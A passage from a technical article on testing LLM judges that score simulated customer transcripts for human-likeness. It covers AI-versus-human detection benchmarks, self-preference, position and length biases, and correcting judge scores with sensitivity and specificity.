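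Other models scored lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 63.2%, or 58.4% when it reasoned the longest, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse than chance. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to Opus 4.6. GPT-3.5 got 39.9%, so it still chose the wrong label more often than the right one.

Hager and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The best judges are newer than the witnesses, so they may have seen text by those witnesses during training, and it isn't clear that they would do as well against AI systems of their own generation. The interrogators were also trying to expose the machine. Customers asking about a parcel don't ask trick questions, so their conversations may contain fewer clues. The persona prompts all described much the same young man or woman. The benchmark has a public leaderboard that accepts new entries, so its ranking of models will soon be out of date.

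A judge trained on these transcripts could also score well by learning patterns that exist only in this dataset. To test this, Hager and colleagues trained two small classifiers. One that used only word frequencies scored 47.0%, but one based on a small language model scored 78.5%, about the same as Opus 4.6 without training on the transcripts. They therefore recommend the benchmark for judges that have not been trained on it.

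### Good simulator or weak judge?

If the shop's judge is right only half the time, either the simulated customers are indistinguishable from real ones or the judge is bad at telling them apart. The score alone can't show which, but a second judge that works differently sometimes can.

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed when the witness had a persona, so the transcripts must still have contained differences between human and AI writing, and Opus 4.6 missed many of them. GPTZero relies on statistical patterns, chiefly how predictable each word is to a language model. A prompt that makes a model write "ngl" and drop its periods evidently doesn't remove those patterns.

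The exception is ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognized as a machine every time, while GPTZero was right in only 59.0% of those pairs. ELIZA picks its replies by rule, so its text lacks the patterns of a language model. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general. Statistical tools don't always work, either. DetectGPT, an open-source tool that also uses word probabilities, scored only 46.3%.

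Accuracy also depends on whether the judge sees one transcript or a pair. GPTZero classified 77.4% of single transcripts correctly and 89.4% of pairs. Judging a single transcript requires a cutoff, which can be set in the wrong place, while judging a pair only requires deciding which witness seems more human.

Testing a judge on single transcripts requires measuring separately how often it recognizes humans and how often it recognizes AI. Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. This is a very poor detection result, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots saw no difference. A judge that calls nearly everyone human will miss nearly every AI participant, even if it finds them slightly less convincing. Asking the same judge to pick the human from pairs of one human and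 one AI transcript would show whether it can tell them apart.

### People as detectors

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared human and automated judges on a much larger scale in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges assessed responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks, including conversation, image captions and eye movements.

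*Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the study, reports accuracy separately for human and AI output, and a single-transcript test needs both figures. People reading conversations recognized 66% of human replies but only 47% of AI replies, for an average of 56.5%. For image captions, the figures were 67% and 46%. People judged conversations between two humans to be human 64% of the time and conversations between two AI systems 57% of the time, a difference that was not significant. BlenderBot, a 2020-era chatbot, was taken for human 67% of the time when talking to another AI system, so a machine didn't have to be very capable to pass.

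The AI judges generally did better than people. When the responses were lists of objects in a picture, the AI judges recognized 72% of the AI responses and 90% of the human ones. But we can learn little about LLM judges from this, because most of the AI judges were simple classifiers that the researchers had trained on labeled examples. The people had no training, which accounts for part of the AI judges' advantage. In one experiment, people got feedback on their answers, and the researchers retrained a classifier on only as many examples as people had seen. People then did better at judging color estimates, though the classifier stayed ahead on objects and eye movements.

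People did much better when they could ask their own questions. In ten live conversations, they identified GPT-3.5 Turbo every time. Antipov reports that they recognized it by its refusals to answer some questions, its typing speed and the length of its messages. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B with its safeguards turned off, people no longer got every answer right. Ten conversations is a very small sample, and the shop's raters would be reading finished transcripts, so they couldn't see typing speed or ask questions.

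### Why a judge can't match both the facts and the panel

When people are bad at telling human transcripts from AI ones, a judge that agrees with them is bad at it too. For example, if the shop's panel labeled 100 transcripts, half from real customers and half from a simulator, and took typos and slang as signs of a human, a judge that agreed with the panel would make the same mistakes.

| Transcripts | True source | Panel | Perfect detector | Perfect mimic of the panel |
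|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with typos and slang | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 20 tidy and polite | Human | AI | Human | AI |
| 25 with typos and slang | AI | Human | AI | Human |
| 25 tidy and polite | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| **Correct** | | **55** | **100** | **55** |
| **Same as panel** | | | **55** | **100** |

The panel is wrong about 45 transcripts. On each of them, any verdict matches either the truth or the panel, but never both. On the other 55, a verdict can match both. If h is the panel's accuracy, then for any judge:

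- accuracy + agreement with the panel ≤ 1 + h

If the panel is right about 55% of transcripts (h = 0.55), a judge that is right about 90% can agree with the panel on at most 65%. A perfect detector would have a kappa of only 0.10 with the panel, so a team that selected judges by agreement would reject it. If the panel does worse than chance, the perfect detector's kappa is negative. In Inverse Turing Bench, interrogators were right about 39.9% of the persona pairs, so a perfect detector would have agreed with them on 39.9% of those pairs and had a kappa of about −0.20.

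Raters can make the same mistakes, as they did in *TwinVoice*. In *Judging the Judges*, people who read the same transcripts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.544 but were right only 60% of the time.

A judge that accurately tells AI from human is better for measuring source distinguishability, while one that reproduces people's judgments, including their mistakes, is better for measuring perceived human-likeness. Opus 4.6 did neither well on the persona pairs. It picked the AI witness as the human 41% of the time, which is too often for a good detector but too far below people's rate of 60% for a good measure of their impressions.

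A judge can also fail both to tell humans from AI and to match people's impressions. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 classified 36.4% of the transcripts correctly, and its verdicts matched those of the original interrogators only 44% of the time and those of the students 56% of the time. So if a judge is a poor detector, the shop can't assume that it shares people's impressions and still has to compare it with a panel.

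### Typos, slang and other cues

The panel in the example is crude, but real people do rely on such cues. *A moral Turing test*, published by Google DeepMind, asked participants whether a person or a language model had written short justifications of moral and other choices. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Their guesses were influenced by length, typos, first-person pronouns and words associated with weighing costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save".

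One participant in *Judging the Judges* was completely certain that a witness was human because it wrote "hbu" and "prob", but the witness was GPT-4o. Another was equally certain that a human witness was a machine, partly because the participant thought nobody would bring chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner.

Cues like these stop working once prompt writers know about them. Typos were decent evidence of a human when models spelled everything correctly, but they are weak evidence if the prompt asks for them. Some students in the 2024 study first looked for formal language and good grammar as signs of a machine, then became suspicious of forced slang and excessive informality. Their accuracy rose a little, even without feedback. A panel's idea of "human-like" can therefore change during one study, and probably changes more over a year. The shop should collect new ratings from time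 to time instead of continuing to tune its judge to an old set.

Longer transcripts don't necessarily make judges more accurate. The students were less accurate on long conversations, perhaps because the original interrogators ended conversations early when the witness gave itself away. On Inverse Turing Bench, accuracy had no simple relationship with length.

Similar explanations are weak evidence that an LLM judge responds to the same features of a transcript as people do. Rathi and colleagues compared the reasons people and models gave for their verdicts, using GPT-4o to sort the reasons into categories. The reasons were very similar. Both groups cited unnatural responses as signs of a machine, and plausible responses and an informal tone as signs of a human. Yet their verdicts agreed at close to chance level. Two judges can both say that they look for an informal tone but disagree about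 which transcripts have it, or they can give reasons that had little to do with their verdicts.

Participants in *A moral Turing test* were also less inclined to agree with a judgment they believed AI had written, whether or not it had. The shop therefore has reason to collect ratings of other qualities, such as clarity, before it asks raters to guess the source. Otherwise, raters who suspect that the customer is a machine may lower all their other ratings.

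### When people are the better judges

People are much better than models at some related tasks. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out who is speaking. A model reads a line from a known character and a reply, then chooses who gave the reply from four described characters or, in one part of the test, five levels of expertise. The dialogue comes from English novels, Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a topic to different audiences. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 68.8% correctly, and most models got between 40% and 60%. Twenty human volunteers averaged 90.8%.

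In one exchange from a Harry Potter novel, Harry wonders to himself why Ron doesn't understand, and someone answers him. The reader can tell from the context that the speaker is Ron, but a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.75 that it was Hermione because the reply's cautious, logical style fit her profile.

Comparing 90.8% with 68.8% is unfair to the models because the items were selected for being hard for models. Zhou and colleagues began with more than 110,000 items and dropped very short replies and every item on which another model, Qwen-max, assigned the right answer a confidence above 50%. The volunteers then saw only items that DeepSeek-R1 had got confidently wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the human result more impressive, and the result is good evidence that people find many of these items easy. But the selection also makes models look worse than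 they would on ordinary dialogue. The best models almost always had the right character among their top two choices. These results are from 2025, and current models may well have narrowed the gap.

The volunteers were right on 90.8% of items, so a perfect judge would match their answers that often. Agreement with them would therefore be a reasonable check on a judge's accuracy. This doesn't hold for every task that involves identifying a person. In *TwinVoice*, annotators picked a person's real reply only 64% of the time, presumably because ordinary people are harder to recognize than characters in novels.

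PersonaEval also doesn't test whether a judge can recognize a machine, because people wrote all the dialogue. Its result matters most to teams that score how well a simulator stays in character. Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge can't assess how well someone plays Ron if it can't tell Ron from Hermione. The equivalent test for the shop would be to give the judge messages from one customer told to be vague and another told to be angry, and ask which is which.

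### A test for the shop's judge

The detection test needs no extra labeling, because the shop already knows which transcripts are real and which are simulated. About 100 pairs give a 95% interval of roughly 10 percentage points either way, and 557 pairs give about 4. Each pair should contain a real and a simulated customer with the same complaint. The shop should first remove giveaways such as different date formats. If a simple classifier based on word frequencies can still separate the two groups, the shop should check which words the classifier uses.

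The simulated transcripts should come from the personas the shop uses, since results for a plain assistant model would greatly overstate the judge's accuracy. It also helps to add a few transcripts from a crude chatbot, as Rathi and colleagues did with ELIZA. A judge that mistakes those for human is either not using the content of the conversation or detecting only the marks of a language model.

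If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the real customer scores higher, with ties counted as half. The shop should also train a classifier on some of its transcripts and test it on others. The two results together are more informative than either alone:

| LLM judge | Trained classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Well above 50% | Well above 50% | The simulated customers differ from real ones, and the judge notices |
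| About 50% | Well above 50% | They differ, but the judge misses it |
| Well below 50% | Well above 50% | The judge notices a difference but takes the simulated customers for the real ones |
| About 50% | About 50% | Neither can find a difference, though a better detector might |

Judging by Inverse Turing Bench, a good persona will probably produce the result in the second row. That result doesn't necessarily mean the simulator needs fixing, because a classifier may be detecting word patterns that don't affect how the chatbot responds. The result in the third row should worry the shop most, because if it used that judge to choose simulators, it would favor those the judge rates as more human than the shop's own customers.

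## Testing the judge for self-preference and other biases

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score output from its own model or model family higher than that output merits. A judge with this bias may rate simulated customers above real ones if it is the same model as the simulator or comes from the same family. In one test by Hathidara and colleagues, GPT-4o was both judge and simulator. Nearly all the research on self-preference concerns the quality of answers, summaries and code, so applying it to human-likeness is partly guesswork.

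### Recognition and familiarity

A judge may prefer its own writing because it recognizes it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. They then showed each model its own summary alongside another summary of the same article, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning (further training) on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

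Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on unrelated properties, such as length and number of vowels, and found the same linear correlation between self-recognition and self-preference. The fine-tuned models did not generally prefer their new summaries to their old ones, so better writing doesn't explain the result. But the researchers acknowledge that this correlation can't prove that self-recognition causes self-preference.

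Later work makes the causal claim more plausible. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to recognize their own text and then used them as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45, but Llama 3.1 8B mostly moved its own answers down. The researchers then trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, and it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places. So teaching a model to claim a text can make it prefer that text. It is less clear how much of an ordinary judge's self-preference arises this way, because the training involved much the same kind of choice as the judging.

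Self-recognition is also hard to separate from quality. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to say they wrote whichever text they consider better. The models recognized their own text well when the alternative came from a weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one.

The other explanation is familiarity, usually measured by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens:

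- perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to that model. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, so a judge that favors predictable text will favor its own text even if it doesn't recognize it as its own.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested eight LLM judges for self-preference on 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges. Most of the six models whose perplexity the researchers could calculate favored answers with lower perplexity, meaning text that was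 more predictable to the model, and treated their own answers much like equally predictable ones from other models. GPT-4 was not among the six, so the study can't show that predictability explains GPT-4's bias.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured both familiarity and family preference in four families of open models. Text from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2, while text from other families had a perplexity of about 4. When they controlled for this difference, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61% but remained significant. They caution that this doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the effect, since something else could make text both more predictable and more highly rated.

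Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared the two explanations. Twelve judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether an output met specific requirements. For two of the three benchmarks, IFEval (following instructions) and LiveCodeBench (programming), a program could check those verdicts. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 marked as passed 38.0% of the programming tests that its own code had failed and 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of about 20. Part of this gap arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Among programs about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty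 bands.

For the nine open-weight judges, Pombal and colleagues also compared outputs of similar perplexity, and separately asked each judge whether it had written each output.

| Benchmark | Ratio among the most predictable outputs | Ratio when the judge recognized its output | Ratio when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical chat) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
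| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

After controlling for perplexity, self-preference remained on LiveCodeBench and, barely, on HealthBench, but not on IFEval. This comparison can use only the most predictable quarter of outputs, because few of a judge's own outputs fall in the other three quarters. Self-preference was clearly associated with a judge's recognition of its own outputs on LiveCodeBench, and less clearly elsewhere. Even on LiveCodeBench, a judge might identify a program as its own because the code looks correct, and pass it for the same reason. The evidence suggests that recognition and familiarity both contribute to self-preference, in proportions that vary with the task.

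### Separating bias from quality

If a judge scores its own output higher than other models' output, it may be biased or its output may really be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, propose subtracting an independent estimate of quality, which they call the gold judgment. Their DBG score is the difference between the biased and the gold judge:

- DBG = share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own output − share in which the gold judgment picks it

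Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers in a comparison with Llama-3.1-70B. It picked them 52.3% of the time, while the gold judgment, a vote among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, picked them 54.5% of the time. Qwen's DBG score is the difference, −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's judgments only with Llama's would suggest self-preference by Qwen, because Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, 2.3 points less often than Qwen did.

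The result depends on how accurate the gold judgment is. On 100 pairs of answers, one model's win rate was 66% by the gold judgment and 63% by human judgment, but the two agreed on only 74 pairs. The gold win rate can therefore be about right even when many individual gold verdicts are wrong.

A judge can also get a high DBG score by being bad at judging. Suppose its own output deserves to win 10% of comparisons, but the judge picks winners at random. It picks its own output 50% of the time, so its DBG score is 40 points even though it has no self-preference. This may explain much of the highest score that Chen, Wang and colleagues report, 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B against a model 140 times its size. To control for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly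 capable model, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

Controlling for answer quality and judge severity can change whether a judge appears to favor its own output. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own output 1.09 points higher than other models' output and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, while a small Qwen model scored its own 0.90 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers added these controls. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers more favorably than outside judges ranked those same answers. A team therefore can't assume it knows whether its judge has this bias.

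For human-likeness, the gold judgment is either the panel's rating or the transcript's true source, depending on the construct being measured. If it is the true source, evaluators can compare how often the judge labels transcripts from its own model family as human with how often it does so for transcripts from other families. A difference could arise because one simulator writes more convincingly than another, so evaluators also need judges from other families to label both sets.

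### Would a judge find its own customers more human?

Researchers have tested this very little, and there are reasons to expect either answer.

If a judge treats familiar, predictable text as more natural, it may give higher human-likeness scores to text from its own model family and lower scores to messy human messages. In the summary experiments, all three models favored their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. Those experiments tested judgments of quality, so applying the result to human-likeness is an inference. Judges have also mistaken machines with a persona prompt for people, but those results don't show whether a judge makes this mistake more often with models from its own family.

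A judge's ability to recognize its own writing raises quality scores but could lower human-likeness scores. The three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. A judge that notices its own style and knows it is a machine should conclude that the customer isn't human. These experiments don't show that judges actually reason this way, though.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* offers the most direct evidence on how judges score human and machine text. GPT-5 Mini gave real users' messages an average of 4.07 for user-likeness and a language model's reconstructions of them 2.94, so a judge doesn't always rate machine text as more human. But the scale rewards short, casual messages, which could produce this gap even if the judge didn't recognize which messages were human. The comparison also doesn't distinguish between text from the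 judge's own model family and text from other models.

A judge may also fail to recognize its own model's text when that model simulates people well. Models tend to identify text as their own when they rate it as good, so a judge might not recognize a curt message full of slang even if its own model wrote it. This is also a guess, but if it is right, recognition would matter most for plain, assistant-like simulators, and familiarity might matter more for those with a strong persona.

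The shop can collect the evidence itself by asking the judge in a separate call whether it wrote each transcript, and by recording the perplexity of the customer's messages if the model provides token probabilities. A positive bias that shrinks among equally predictable transcripts would suggest familiarity, while a negative bias that is strongest among transcripts the judge labels as its own would suggest recognition. The two effects could cancel out, so zero overall bias doesn't rule out either.

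### A crossed design

Every judge should score every simulator so that self-preference can be measured. Suppose simulators A and B come from two model families, there is one judge from each family, and people rate the same transcripts. The scores are all invented and range from 0 to 1.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Judge B | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Human raters | 0.52 | 0.51 |

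The own-family excess is how far a judge's score exceeds the human rating for its own family's simulator, minus how far it does so for the other simulator:

- Judge A: (0.62 − 0.52) − (0.50 − 0.51) = 0.11
- Judge B: (0.56 − 0.51) − (0.48 − 0.52) = 0.09

Subtracting the second difference removes a judge's overall tendency to score high or low. Using the human ratings as a baseline removes the effect of real differences between the simulators. If people had rated A at 0.62 and B at 0.50, judge A's excess would be 0, because its preference for A would match theirs.

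The bias matters here because people see almost no difference between the simulators, yet each judge scores its own clearly higher. The shop would choose simulator A if it used judge A and simulator B if it used judge B.

Without human raters, the shop could still calculate the sum of the two excesses, (0.62 − 0.50) + (0.56 − 0.48) = 0.20. It would know that the average excess is 0.10 but not how the total divides between the judges, and one judge might account for all of it.

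Awuni and colleagues used a larger version of this design to measure preferences for answers. Judges from four model families compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Judges favored their own family's answers more than other judges favored those same answers, by 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi and by 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. A simpler measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, gave 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, but it mostly tracked how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95.

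This didn't require human ratings because each judge had to divide the same total support among the families, so no judge could be more generous overall than another. With scores from 1 to 5, one judge can be. In the invented table, simulator A gets 0.14 more from judge A than from judge B, partly because judge A gives higher scores overall.

One simulator per family is also too few. If judge A scores long messages higher and simulator A happens to write them, the resulting own-family excess would be due to message length rather than family. The shop should use at least two simulators from each family, give them all the same personas and tasks, and include real customers as another column.

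### Position, length and register

Position bias is the easiest to test, because swapping the order of two transcripts changes nothing else. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the swap changed 55.4% of verdicts, and 78.8% of Gemma 2's. Panickssery and colleagues found that it changed 25% of verdicts for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. These are old models, and current ones may well be more consistent, but the test takes little effort.

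A high rate can also indicate position bias rather than random noise. If a judge prefers one transcript but picks it only with probability p each time, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. If it instead ignores the content and picks the first transcript with probability q, they will differ with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's 78.8% is too high for random noise and fits a judge that picks the first transcript about 88% of the time.

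Counting verdicts that change when the order is swapped as ties removes the position bias but can hide self-preference. Awuni and colleagues measured an average own-family excess of 6.7 points this way, compared with 21.1 points among only the pairs whose verdict stayed the same. The difference shows how much a measured preference can shrink when half the verdicts become ties. The higher figure isn't a better estimate, though, because judges that change their verdicts less often contribute more of those pairs.

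Length bias is harder to test because adding words often adds meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues tried to pad scientific claims without changing their meaning, but some of the padding included phrases like "as is well known", which adds a new claim. The researchers filtered out such phrases, but annotators still disagreed so much about the longer versions that the team dropped both kinds of length edit.

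Brevity may be part of what makes a customer's message seem human, so a judge could be right to score a message lower after someone doubles its length. The shop should have its panel rate the short and long versions too, and check whether the judge's scores change more than the panel's.

The shop should also check how well length alone predicts the panel's ratings. Chen and colleagues found that a program given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. In RewardBench, another set of preference data, the preferred answer must be no longer than the rejected one. This rule was meant to control for length, but it makes always choosing the shorter answer right for 59.7% of the pairs. If a word count predicts the panel's ratings nearly as well as the judge does, the judge's agreement with the panel is weak evidence that it measures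 anything more than length.

To test whether register (how formal the language is) affects the judge's score, researchers can rewrite a customer's messages more formally while keeping every fact and request. Whether the score should change depends on the construct being measured, as with length. Formality is relevant to how human the customer seems, but not to whether the customer asked for a refund.

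### Edits that should and shouldn't change the score

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges across four domains, using harmless edits and edits that change the correct answer. The harmless edits to a scientific claim, for example, reordered its clauses or changed its formatting, while the others made it cover more cases or sound more certain. The judges averaged 0.945 for stability under harmless edits but only 0.319 for responsiveness to edits that changed the correct answer. Three people independently labeled all 478 pairs without knowing which version was edited, and the researchers kept only the edits whose effect a majority confirmed.

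The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1% of the meaningful edits, while Llama 4 Scout responded to 9.3%. The judges responded more often to edits that broadened a claim to more cases (38.3%) than to edits that made a claim more certain (26.2%). They most often missed the removal of a hedge such as "may".

Most of the judges were small, cheap models, and stronger ones might do better. The construct was also narrow. But a team that tested only stability would have approved all seven judges.

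The shop can run the same kind of test by separating how a customer types from what the customer does. Suppose the chatbot has offered a voucher for a late parcel. The shop makes two edited versions of the customer's reply and gives them, along with the original, to two judges. One judge labels the customer's conduct, here whether the customer accepts the voucher, and the other scores perceived human-likeness.

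| Version | Customer's reply | Judge of conduct | Judge of perceived human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "I don't want a voucher. Please refund me." | Refuses | Original score |
| Typos added | "I dont want a vuocher. Plese refund me." | Should still answer "refuses" | Should change as much as the panel's rating does |
| Conduct changed | "I'd like the voucher. Please don't refund me." | Should answer "accepts" | Should change as much as the panel's rating does |

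For the judge of conduct, stability is the share of typo edits that leave its label unchanged, and responsiveness is the share of conduct edits that change the label correctly. If the label changes with the typos but not with the acceptance, the judge is measuring typing rather than conduct.

Neither edit has an obvious correct effect on the judge's rating of perceived human-likeness. Typos may make a message seem more human, and a person who accepts a voucher is just as human as one who refuses. So the panel has to rate every version. The test is also more informative if some conduct edits are implausible, such as having a customer who has twice threatened to cancel warmly thank the chatbot for repeating itself.

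Suppose, again with invented figures, that typos raise the panel's average rating by 0.3 points and the judge's by 1.2, while implausible conduct lowers the panel's rating by 1.0 and the judge's by 0.2. The judge then gives far too much weight to typing and too little to behavior. A simulator could raise its score by misspelling words without making its customers behave more like people.

Typo edits should use mistakes that people make, such as missing apostrophes and slips to a neighboring key. Conduct edits should keep the length, slang and number of typos the same. They should usually be made in the customer's last message, because otherwise the chatbot's next reply may no longer make sense. Several people should confirm that each edit changed only what it was meant to, and a model that writes the edits shouldn't also be the judge. The shop should edit both real and simulated transcripts,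 since a judge could respond differently to the two.

### Remedies and what they leave behind

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a different model family, but that judge can still be too generous. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) describes a system that uses simulated users to suggest interface improvements. Its developers generated the suggestions with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and chose GPT-5.4 as the judge to avoid self-preference. Compared with human annotators, GPT-5.4 still had a false-positive rate of 0.43. Adding one sentence telling it to be conservative raised its kappa with the annotators from 0.40 to 0.48, and switching to GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.591. Different families may also have learned from similar data or from one another's output, so a judge from another family isn't necessarily independent.

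A panel of judges reduces self-preference more reliably. Pombal and colleagues found that on LiveCodeBench, a vote among five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18, a large improvement but still far from 1. The judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of families.

A panel can also be biased against a simulator whose family has no judge on it. In the invented crossed design, the two judges' average scores are 0.55 for simulator A and 0.53 for simulator B, close to the human ratings of 0.52 and 0.51. Suppose the design also included simulator C, from a third family, which people rate at 0.52. If the judges score it as they score each other's simulators, judge A gives it 0.51 and judge B gives it 0.48. Its average of about 0.50 puts it last, even though people rate it as highly as A. The panel should include a judge from every competing family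 or from none of them.

Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference with rubrics than with direct comparisons, but some remained even when a program could check the requirements. On HealthBench, whose criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias. Pombal and colleagues also found that dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference, so the shop could look at those criteria first. It shouldn't drop them automatically, because a criterion may be hard to judge and still be part of what the shop means by "human-like".

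Hiding which model wrote a transcript is easy and worth doing, but it probably won't reduce self-preference much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that revealing the author's identity unexpectedly reduced self-preference by about 8%. Labels can still bias a judge, especially if they are wrong. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on two summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary labeled as their own on one of the two news datasets.

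Style normalization means rewriting all the material in one style before giving it to the judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers, which reduced Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score from 18.7 to 7.2 points in one style and Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4 to 5.9 in another. This could work well for the shop's judge of conduct if the rewriting keeps every request and refusal. It would ruin a test of perceived human-likeness, because the rewriting removes the typos, brevity and slang that the panel responds to and turns real customers' messages into machine text.

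None of these remedies removes errors that the judges share. Pombal and colleagues looked at requirements that every model's output had failed, so the only correct verdict was "fail". Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, would have been about zero if the judges' mistakes had been independent. It was 0.154 on LiveCodeBench and 0.308 on IFEval, so the judges tended to pass the same failures, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

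The own-family excess can't reveal such an error either, because it only compares how a judge treats its own family with how it treats others. If every judge scores polite, tidy customers too high, every simulator may benefit equally, which would leave the excess at zero. The column for real customers can reveal the error. Suppose people rate real customers at 0.60 and both judges rate them at 0.45, while the judges' scores for the simulators match the human ratings. Then both judges underrate real people, and adding a third judge with the same bias would only make the result look more certain.

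## Correcting scores for judge error and reporting uncertainty

The shop can measure how often its judge is wrong and adjust the average score accordingly, even though it can't remove every bias. The calculation is simplest if the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript is human-like. The panel's majority verdict then serves as the correct answer.

### Sensitivity and specificity

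Sensitivity (Se) is the share of transcripts the panel finds human-like that the judge passes. Specificity (Sp) is the share of transcripts the panel finds not human-like that the judge fails. The shop estimates both from a calibration set, a sample of transcripts that both the panel and the judge have labeled.

Let θ be the share of transcripts that the panel would pass and p the share that the judge passes. The judge's passes are partly correct and partly mistaken:

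- p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)
- θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The second line solves the first for θ. This formula is called the Rogan-Gladen correction and was published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the judge passes 70% of simulator A's transcripts, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. The corrected rate is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If the panel would pass 60 of 100 transcripts, the judge would pass 54 of those 60 and 16 of the other 40, for a total of 70, which matches the observed 70%.

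The judge also passes 70% of simulator B's transcripts. But B uses slang that makes the judge more likely than the panel to mistake its messages for human ones, so specificity is only 0.4. The corrected rate is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. The two simulators have the same raw score, yet the panel would find A's customers human-like almost twice as often. If the shop used A's error rates to correct B's score, it would get 60% for both and miss this difference.

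*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a raw score is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For simulator A, the judge's two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 80%. Raw scores also understate differences between simulators. The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. If the judge's error rates are the same for two simulators, the difference between their raw scores is J times the true difference. With J = 0.5, a true gap of 20 points shows up as 10.

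If J is 0, the judge passes both kinds of transcript equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge beats random guessing. The correction can also fail with a better judge if there are too few labels of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items exist in a catalog. For one catalog, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

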